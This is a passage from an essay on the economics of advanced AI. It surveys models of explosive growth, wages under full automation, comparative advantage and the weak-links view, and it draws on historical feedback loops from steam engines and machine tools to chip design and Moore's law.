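Robots cannot build more land, so Trammell and Korinek assume that land and other natural resources receive a fixed 5 per cent of income, since their actual share is lower and not appreciably rising. The other 95 per cent goes to machines and labour, and under full automation, nearly all of that goes to machines.

The effect on growth comes from reinvestment. If better technology raises output by 1 per cent and the stock of machines grows in step with output, the added machines raise output further. With a 95 per cent share, machines add another 0.95 per cent, then 0.90 per cent, and so on, bringing the total to 20 per cent. With their present share of about a third, the total is only 1.5 per cent. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would therefore grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 1.5. Land keeps this growth steady rather than explosive,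 but the rate is still more than ten times higher.

The calculation assumes that land's share stays at 5 per cent however scarce land becomes. If producers could not economise on land and energy easily enough, the share would rise and resources would limit growth. Trammell and Korinek consider this possibility remote, because people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But at 20 per cent growth, output would increase 5,000-fold in 43 years, so energy use would reach that limit within a working lifetime unless energy efficiency improved greatly.

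In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett predicts that resource limits will eventually push wages below subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland kept wages near that level, but they could not stay below it for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AGI workers might need less energy than a person, so competition from them could hold wages below the human minimum. Barnett guesses the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

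Land alone would probably not produce the earlier date. With a land share of 5 per cent and machines that substitute perfectly for workers, a hundredfold increase in workers and machines together lowers the wage by about a fifth, and a millionfold increase halves it. If substitution is imperfect, more productive machines still raise wages as long as the elasticity of substitution is below 20. A collapse within 20 years would need a tighter bottleneck. Barnett suggests that physical capital such as railways and factories could be that bottleneck, because AGI might multiply much faster, leaving a vast workforce with too little to work with.

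### What a person saves in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that enough computing power can do any job, including physical work with the help of machines, and that computing power keeps growing. Computers then eventually do all the weak links, such as producing energy and food, perhaps alongside people. Some work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, may remain entirely human. From that point, output is the sum of what computers and people contribute, as in Y = AK + BL, whatever the economy looked like before. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

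The wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of a surveyor's time takes computing power that could otherwise produce £30 of goods, the surveyor can earn up to £30 an hour. The wage stays above zero because hiring the surveyor frees that computing power for other uses. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because the number of computers can grow while the number of people stays roughly fixed. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^18 calculations a second at most, or about 10^28 for everyone alive, and cites an estimate that computers might eventually reach 10^54.

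Total wages nevertheless stay at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a group of workers who leave for a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could produce more there than they earn in the economy with AI, their leaving would raise total output. A competitive economy has no such gains left, so they must already earn at least as much as they could produce in the zone.

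The proof fails if the zone has to compete with computers for scarce land or energy. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would be better off than they are today, and point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Individual workers can also lose in Restrepo's model, where people with scarce skills lose their premium once computers can do the last of their tasks. The loss is sudden if it comes from a better algorithm, and gradual if the algorithm already exists and firms are waiting for enough computing power.

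Adding automated research to Restrepo's model improves the outlook for wages. Better technology makes both people and computers more productive, so wages rise, though more slowly than output. Growth is not explosive, but only because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate, which leaves out the feedback from output to computing power.

All of this depends on AI being completely flexible. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if a single essential physical task cannot be automated at any finite cost, human labour persists however much computing power there is. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects.) If computing power is limited, a very high cost has the same effect.

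### Comparative advantage and its conditions

Some economists reply that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026, bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least value elsewhere. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to a patient and an hour with a human doctor $200. If the computing power behind the AI doctor could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering instead, using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job.

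The human doctor's pay depends on how much that computing power can earn elsewhere. If its price fell to $900, a patient would be $100 better off after paying for the AI doctor, so the human doctor could charge at most $100 to offer the same gain. If the price fell to $800, the human doctor would have to work for free to match the AI doctor's offer.

Smith expects the price to hold up, because more AI makes society richer and so increases demand for AI. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power falls as computers become plentiful, then settles at a constant level. Smith and Restrepo disagree about whether valuable new uses for computing power will appear as fast as new computers do.

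Restrepo also explains why people and computers would not simply divide the work between them, as two trading countries might. If only people did some essential task, their limited number would hold back the whole economy. Computers would therefore do part of that task too, and their cost would set the price people could charge.

Smith's claim depends on what limits AI. Comparative advantage protects people when AI is limited by something they don't need, such as computing power. Energy and land don't meet this condition because people need them too, so Smith favours some restriction on how much of them data centres may use. Epoch AI objects that comparative advantage ensures only that trade is worthwhile, and that wages could still be too low to buy food. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 essay, adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who receives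 the gains.

### Are workers like horses?

Leontief (1983) made the best-known comparison in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicting that people would lose their leading role in production as horses had lost theirs in farming. Horses benefited from technology for a long time. *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960, after cars and tractors had spread, only three million were left.

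Horses were displaced once machines could do a wider range of work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* contrasts canals and railways, which left horses with plenty to do, with the internal combustion engine, which eventually replaced them in practically every role. The early signs were misleading. A 1915 tractor sales booklet still told farmers that some horses would always be needed for light jobs, and as late as 1940 most farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Productivity figures would have been misleading too. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses, because there were fewer horses to divide it by.

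The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen to people. Trammell and Korinek observe that total spending on horses has risen and fallen since then without approaching zero, so a better substitute need not end demand for the original. This is only limited reassurance, because that spending went to far fewer animals, and the human population would not shrink to match demand for its labour.

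Ownership is a more important difference. In Smith's account, horses lost out because their owners found better uses for urban land and for the time spent looking after them. A horse had no income except its keep, while people own houses, land and shares. Hanson notes that if people kept a constant share of all capital, income per person could rise rapidly while wages fell. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. They have an interest in that conclusion because their company, Mechanize, is in the automation business. The conclusion also depends on how widely ownership of the machines is shared, since a person who lives on wages alone would be much closer to the horse's position.

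Leontief had made the political point himself in 1979, when he said that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support the incomes of people who lost work. But Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality between the owners of AI and everyone else could give the owners overwhelming political power. The vote might then protect workers less than Leontief hoped.

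## The view that AI continues a long process of automation

Machines have taken over one task after another since the Industrial Revolution, and Aghion and colleagues modelled AI as the latest stage of that process. If it took all the great inventions of the past 150 years to keep US growth at 2 per cent, AI may just be the next such invention. In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones raised the possibility that AI would keep growth at that rate for another 50 years.

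Every past technology was narrower than AI might become, so history alone cannot settle the matter. The case for continuity also needs a mechanism, and weak links provide one. Conversable Economist recounts the best-known example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal called an O-ring. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, in which a single bad step can ruin the whole product. In a milder example, Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

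### Why one scarce task limits the rest

Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a model in which output requires many tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one. Output follows the formula given earlier for machines and labour, with tasks in place of those inputs.

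Suppose that producing grain takes only ploughing and threshing, that each accounts for half the cost, and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Even unlimited threshing would then only double output, and any further increase would require more ploughing. The same arithmetic applies with thousands of tasks, so any task that can't be expanded limits total output.

The general rule needs only the share of income, s, that a group of tasks earns. If those tasks become limitless and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

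(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is one, so infinite software would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.02), a gain of about 2 per cent. Output would double if the tasks that account for half of all income could be done without limit. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

| Tasks that become limitless | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
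|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks by income | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks by income | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses a σ of 0.3. At that value, AI that did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work would raise output by about 19 per cent, about as much as nine years of ordinary growth. The gain would happen only once, so it would be a difference in degree.

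The calculation is a simplified first step, and it assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If cognitive workers, physical workers and machines each earn a third of income, and the cognitive workers all move to physical tasks and do them as well as the existing workers, labour on those tasks doubles. The gain then rises from 19 to about 48 per cent. Investing some of the extra output in new machines would increase it further.

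The results in the table also depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti argue for a low value from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Those studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks, which σ excludes, so their estimates should be an upper limit for σ. A review of many such estimates gives 0.3, and two more recent studies give between 0.4 and 0.7. The share of business income earned by computers has also fallen since 2000, as expected if computing complements other inputs. However, the upper end of the range is much less favourable to the continuity view, because with a σ of 0.7, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by about 2.6.

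The newest version of the paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), came out in November. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) highlights two of its results for tasks worth 1 per cent of output. A tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks adds less than 1 per cent to output, while a tenfold fall immediately cuts output by 68 per cent. The second figure corresponds to a σ of 0.2, which makes the links even weaker than in March.

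Neely compares this with two failures in US aviation that November. A newly installed router at one radio facility in Arkansas halted flights across the country, and days later Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance broke down. These cases support a low σ in the short run, but Delta's crews kept some flights moving by doing the work by hand. People find more ways around a broken link when they have decades to do so. An elasticity that fits the first hours of a breakdown may therefore be too low for a forecast to 2075.

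### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to measure what automation has contributed so far. They use official US statistics for private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate data for farming, car-making, retail, software and computers. They aim to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. This growth has averaged 1.2 per cent a year in private business.

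Official statistics do not record when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti estimated this in what they call a "heroic measurement", using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches sources and writes reports. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, such as engine assembly in car-making, and estimated the share of each task that machines did in successive decades. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

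The method also needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks have, on average, higher labour costs than other tasks. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find slow and difficult, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

With these two ingredients, they can separate improvements in machines from improvements in people. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce concentrates on the others, which makes labour more productive. In the model this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or about 2.4 per cent a year. The statistics imply that labour became more productive by 2.3 per cent a year, so automation accounts for all of it. People seem to have become hardly any better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one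 in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and think the answer is probably not much. (The statistics already allow for longer schooling.)

In every sector, by contrast, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, and in private business as a whole the gap is 3.6 points. Capital earned 35 per cent of income on average, so the 3.6-point gap contributed about 1.3 points a year (0.35 × 3.6) to productivity growth, enough to explain all of it.

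Replacing people with machines brings no immediate gain. A farm switches from flails to a threshing machine when threshing a sack of grain costs the same either way, so it saves no money that year. The gain comes later, as the machine gets better and the labourer would not have. To measure these later gains, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. Productivity growth in private business would have been 87 per cent lower. The tasks still done by people would have held back output even as the machines improved, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 per cent.

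On this account, steady growth has depended on machines continually spreading to new tasks, and AI will continue that spread. The weakest evidence is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate were half that estimate, the machines' lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The result is less sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.1, 57 per cent of growth would still be lost. In the January version, the lead was at least 5 points and essentially all growth was lost, but Jones and Tonetti warned that their use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in the results.

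### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations of the future. Output funds new ideas, which improve machines. The machines then take over more tasks, and output rises again. This feedback loop, which they call a flywheel, covers both the production of goods and research itself.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. That simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so 2060 is better understood as 40 years after such a change begins.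 In a later run Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while the slower simulation hardly changes.

The difference between the simulations comes down to the strength of the feedback loop, which again has a threshold at one. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Strength = (0.5 + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3

The 0.5 is the percentage by which they assume people improve each year, and the 3 is the growth rate of total output. An automation rate of 1.7 per cent gives a strength of about 1, or 0.95 in the exact calculation. The computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent gives a strength of 2, which makes growth explosive.

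Even the simulation that continues past patterns is therefore only just below the threshold. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, a strength of 0.95 leads to growth of 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time. If σ were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the formula would give a strength of 1.3, and growth would eventually explode.

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can eventually do everything, growth explodes in both simulations. If 3 per cent of tasks always require people, growth falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, which lies between the two, human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, and capital's share is stable at about 36 per cent. In the slower simulation, all three paths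 look the same for 75 years. The best-developed model of continuity therefore predicts continuity for two or three generations, but allows for the explosion Good predicted after that.

Jones, too, treats AI as more than just another machine. The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* describes one scenario in which AI greatly accelerates growth and another in which business continues as usual, and Jones expects the outcome to fall somewhere between them. Growth might exceed 5 per cent a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. According to the author's note in a Chinese translation, 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to become a paid employee of Anthropic, which first made contact after the essay was complete.

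### Why adoption takes time

In the model, firms start using a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker. Real firms take longer, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for continuity on this delay. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years, because organisations, safety requirements and institutions change slowly.

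Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention. A model's test scores therefore reveal little about its economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that the scores do not even show whether products built on the model are useful.

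Their main analogy is electrification. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. The economic historian Paul David, whom Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones also thinks that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

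Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that many readers came round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, because a single product should not change anybody's mind about a process that takes decades. By the same reasoning, an impressive release should not refute them. The guide also distinguishes access from adoption. Millions of people can open a new AI tool on the day it comes out, but fitting it into their work takes much longer.

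There is good evidence that earlier technologies spread slowly, and even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this part of the argument. That history is weaker evidence about AI. AI spread through Anthropic's own programming in little more than a year, although an AI company is the easiest place for it to spread. A delay also doesn't show how large the eventual effect will be. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that past technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data, so the lack of a visible effect today is to be expected whether or not AI differs in kind.

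Economists can accept the argument from delay without doubting the technology. Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That is far above earlier economists' estimates. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu that expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put the figure at 0.7. Growth of 4 to 5 per cent would break with the past if it lasted, so economists who reject an explosion in growth can still expect AI to differ in kind from earlier machinery.

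### What the critics dispute

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Criticism of the weak-links model involves both AI's economic effects and its rate of progress.

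One objection to the model is that its list of tasks is fixed, although people now do work that nobody did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti reply that most new work is a new way of doing something old. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. When tasks are complements, adding an essential task can reduce output, because it adds another weak link. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

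This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the results depend on how broadly one defines a task. Digital cameras made developing film unnecessary instead of automating it. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the camera is a new procedure for the broader task of producing a picture, and it removed a weak link without a machine having to do that work. A list of narrower tasks would have counted film developing as essential. If AI often lets firms avoid a difficult task instead of performing it, counting the tasks that machines cannot yet do will exaggerate the obstacles.

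The assumed pace of automation matters more. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest run, and attributes nearly all the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will take over some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building, for several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The low elasticity would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things such as energy rather than human labour. The blog also objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can learn many kinds of task.

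The computer-industry simulation is a partial answer to this, since it was meant to represent AI as a break with the past. But automation in the simulation is much slower than Bayesian Investor has in mind. For the human share of tasks to fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to 1 per cent in 2035, machines would have to take over more than a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. In computer manufacturing and software, the fastest-automating industries in the data, they took over at most about 4 per cent a year. The data contain no precedent for a fivefold acceleration, but general-purpose robots would be unprecedented too. Bayesian Investor's case for such robots rests largely on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and on the assumption that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

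The weak-links view and the argument from flexibility both imply that growth takes off once machines can do everything essential, but they differ on how soon that will be.

Another criticism is that the forecast relies on past relationships that AI might change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier ideas, or help researchers choose better experiments, and either would change the research equation. The model also assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in the same proportion, but companies have a strong incentive to direct research at weak links, which are scarce and so earn high returns.

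Jones and Tonetti have not answered these points in detail, but they show that their main findings about the past hold for different values of σ. The estimates they cite also come from decades in which firms were free to choose what to research. If companies have always aimed their research at bottlenecks, past automation rates already reflect this. To raise those rates, AI would have to make such research more effective than before, not merely more attractive.

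The same critic suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers would grow through investment in AI. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already counts AI systems as capital, so a digital worker is a machine that can do a new range of tasks. The more important omission is a feedback loop specific to AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves tractors, computers and AI systems alike, and research draws on the output of the whole economy. The model does not separately represent AI systems that speed up AI research, or bottlenecks within that research. It therefore assumes, and cannot test, that AI's feedback loop is of the same kind as those of earlier machines.

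## Whether earlier machines also improved themselves

We can partly check Jones and Tonetti's assumption against history, because machines have helped people make better machines since at least the eighteenth century. These feedback loops differed in how much of the work people still had to do.

### Coal, steam and iron

Water limited how deep British miners could dig. They could haul it up in buckets or drive a drainage tunnel into the hillside, but many deep seams remained out of reach. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam-powered pump to drain coal mines at Dudley in the English Midlands, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Coal Mining in the British Industrial Revolution*. The engine burned coal and let miners dig more of it. It wasted so much fuel that it was most useful where coal was cheap, as Lumen Learning's *Iron Making* explains, and coal was cheapest at the mine.

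*The Triumvirate* (2021), a history of early steam power, describes how engines also ventilated mines and lifted ore. Furnaces with steam-driven bellows used coal from the mines to smelt iron, and some of that iron was used to build more engines.

The table shows the energy that England and Wales obtained from coal. The growth rates follow from historical estimates reproduced by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*

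| Period | Energy from coal, start to end (petajoules) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 7 to 84 | 1.8% |
| 1700–1750 | 84 to 141 | 1.0% |
| 1750–1800 | 141 to 409 | 2.2% |
| 1800–1850 | 409 to 1,689 | 2.9% |

Coal use was already growing by 1.8 per cent a year before Newcomen's engine, and growth slowed in the half-century that included its invention. Growth then sped up for a hundred years. A strengthening loop could explain this, but growing towns and ironworks would have needed more coal anyway.

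Steam engines provided power to drain mines, which helped to supply fuel and iron for more engines, but they didn't help anybody design better ones. Miners still dug the coal, craftsmen built the engines, and inventors such as James Watt improved them. The loop therefore resembled self-replication more than self-improvement, though people did much of the work of replication too.

### Machine tools that made machine tools

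Watt's engine depended on a loop closer to self-improvement. In 1765, Watt thought of saving fuel by condensing the steam outside the cylinder, but for ten years he could not build a satisfactory full-sized engine. The trouble, according to Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916), was that nobody could make a cylinder round enough. One 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another, and Watt tried to seal the gaps around the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats.

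The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem of boring an accurate cylinder in 1774, with a machine whose cutter ran along a heavy bar supported at both ends. Two years later, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. Wilkinson also ordered the first engine from Boulton and Watt's works to blow the bellows of an ironworks, so the engine that his boring machine had made practical helped to make iron for more machines.

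Wilkinson's invention was an early machine tool, a power-driven machine for cutting or shaping metal. In 1775, a machinist worked mainly with a hammer, a chisel and a file. By 1850, workshops had largely the same equipment as in Roe's time, and most of the change came between 1800 and 1840.

One of the most important advances was the slide rest, a carriage that holds the cutting tool and guides it along the metal. Several people had invented versions of it before Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, made it practical. Accuracy then depended on the machine more than on the worker's grip, so a good lathe could cut accurate parts for another lathe. Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* that the slide rest replaced "the hand itself" rather than a particular tool. He also noted that steam engines drove the boring machines needed to make the cylinders of large steam engines.

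Before machine tools, highly skilled craftsmen made machines largely by hand. Marx argued that mechanised industry could expand only as fast as the number of these craftsmen, which grew slowly because their work was almost an art. Machine tools eased this limit on making machines but did much less to ease the limit on inventing them.

Roe traces the inventions through people who trained one another. Maudslay worked for the lockmaker Joseph Bramah, and Joseph Clement worked for both men. Joseph Whitworth then worked for Maudslay and Clement. Maudslay standardised screw threads in one workshop, Clement began making standard tools for cutting them, and Whitworth standardised threads throughout England. The machines made each improvement easier to reproduce, but people passed on the knowledge that led to the next one.

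Knowledge also passed between industries. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, notes that the earliest bicycles in England and the United States came from sewing-machine factories. Lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs later cut crankpins for locomotives. After 1900, the car industry became the toolmakers' largest customer and bought 25 to 30 per cent of their output. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, takes from this history the general ideas that different industries came to need the same technical solutions and that toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge by serving them. A study of lathes alone would miss much of this loop, because bicycle and car makers were part of it.

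### Computers that helped to design chips

Chip design before modern AI is a closer precedent, because computers did some of the mental work. Engineers laid out the Intel 4004, a 1971 processor with about 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. During the 1970s, they began using programs to simulate circuits before manufacturing them. By the end of the 1980s, other programs could turn a written description of a circuit's function into a network of components and place each one on the chip. No team could arrange billions of transistors by hand, so designing each new generation of chips came to require computers built from earlier chips.

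People still decided what a chip should do, wrote the design programs and invented new manufacturing processes. A faster computer let engineers test more designs in a day, but it ran the same programs as before. In this respect it resembled the optimising compiler that Yudkowsky compared to a bond whose interest nobody reinvests. Programmers had to improve the design programs, and better chips did not increase the number of programmers.

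### What it took to keep chips improving

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines how much research this took. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired.

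*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that keeping up with Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since chips have kept improving at the same percentage rate, research productivity has fallen by the same factor, even though the researchers had much better computers. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes similar declines in many other fields, and Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

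Research increased 18-fold over 40 years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase. Spread evenly over those doublings, the rise in research means that each doubling required about 16 per cent more researchers than the last. This agrees with the ratio of about five between λ and β in the research equation that Trammell and Korinek give for semiconductors.

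Suppose that chips had done the research, and that the number of researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling of transistors would have brought 100 per cent more researchers, when 16 per cent more was enough to keep the pace steady, so progress would have accelerated. If researchers never duplicated one another's work (a λ of one), the elasticity of the loop would have been about 1.8, compared with about 0.8 with human researchers.

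The calculation is only illustrative, because better chips also need new factories, which take years to build no matter how many researchers there are. But it changes the interpretation of Bloom and colleagues' result, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as evidence that the elasticity is well below the threshold of one in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. For chips, the shortfall was fairly small, and a loop that supplied its own researchers could have more than made up for it.

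### Why the loops did not run away

Large improvements to machine tools seem to have become rare. Roe, writing more than 70 years after the burst of invention ended, reports many refinements since then but little change in general principles. Extra accuracy also became less valuable. Watt's engine failed when its cylinder was badly shaped and worked once the cylinder was accurate to the thickness of a shilling. Making the cylinder ten times more accurate could not have made as much difference.

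Even when a machine kept improving, the rest of the economy limited the effect, as the weak-links view predicts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson notes that in rich countries mining, energy, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity, while about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. He concludes that a dramatic acceleration would need something that replaced or greatly improved human labour.

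Research in all of these loops was also limited by the supply of engineers. A good lathe could help to make a hundred more lathes, but it could not produce more engineers as skilled as Henry Maudslay. Employers trained more engineers and paid others to leave other work, but this cost more each time and drew on a limited population.

### When technology did produce more inventors

Over many centuries, technology increased the number of inventors, because better farming could feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of long-run growth on this in 1993. Everyone has some chance of thinking of something useful, and many people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population produces more ideas. Better technology then supports a still larger population.

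In a simple version of the theory, population grows in step with technology, and technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If one took 900 years, the next would take 450 and the one after that 225, so the population would become infinite after 1,800 years. The mathematics is the same as in Good's intelligence explosion with an ω of one, except that people do the research. Kremer supported the theory with estimates of world population going back hundreds of thousands of years.

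The loop weakened when greater wealth stopped leading to larger families. As Bouscasse and colleagues note, modern fertility research emphasises that parents with higher incomes may invest more in each child instead of having more children. Output could then keep growing without a matching increase in potential inventors.

Hanson describes the same history as a series of eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. The figures for the hunting and gathering era measure population, and those for the industrial era measure world output. Population and output grew at about the same rate in the farming era.

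| Era | Time for one doubling | Number of doublings | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60 times |

Another jump of between 60 and 250 times would shorten the doubling time of the world economy from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own factors imply. Hanson says it would be foolish to ignore the patterns we see or to expect all of them to continue. Two jumps are a very small sample, and Hanson admits that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose.

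Kremer and Hanson agree that growth has accelerated enormously, but their accounts have different implications for AI. Kremer attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop, so restoring the link from technology to the number of researchers might restart the acceleration. Hanson describes growth as steady for thousands of years at a time, until a few exceptional innovations changed the rate. His account offers a precedent for another jump, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would cause one. If the data were good enough, one could test the two accounts by checking whether doubling times shortened within the farming era.

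### When English growth began

Bouscasse and colleagues looked for the start of productivity growth in English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model can be written as:

Wage = (1 − α) × A × (land/workers)^α

Here A is productivity and α measures the importance of land. Land is fixed, so wages rise when the population falls. If α is 0.5, halving the number of workers raises the wage by 41 per cent, and the gain disappears once the population recovers. But if the wage is still 10 per cent higher after the population returns to its old level, productivity must have risen by 10 per cent.

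The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues provided a natural test. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 while real wages rose substantially, and then both trends reversed. By 1630, wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together. In the full model, productivity growth is zero until about 1600, about 2 per cent per decade from then until 1800, and 5 per cent per decade between 1810 and 1860.

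Growth began more than a century before Newcomen's engine, so steam cannot have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier developments, including printing, the spread of literacy, the Reformation and the growth of international trade.

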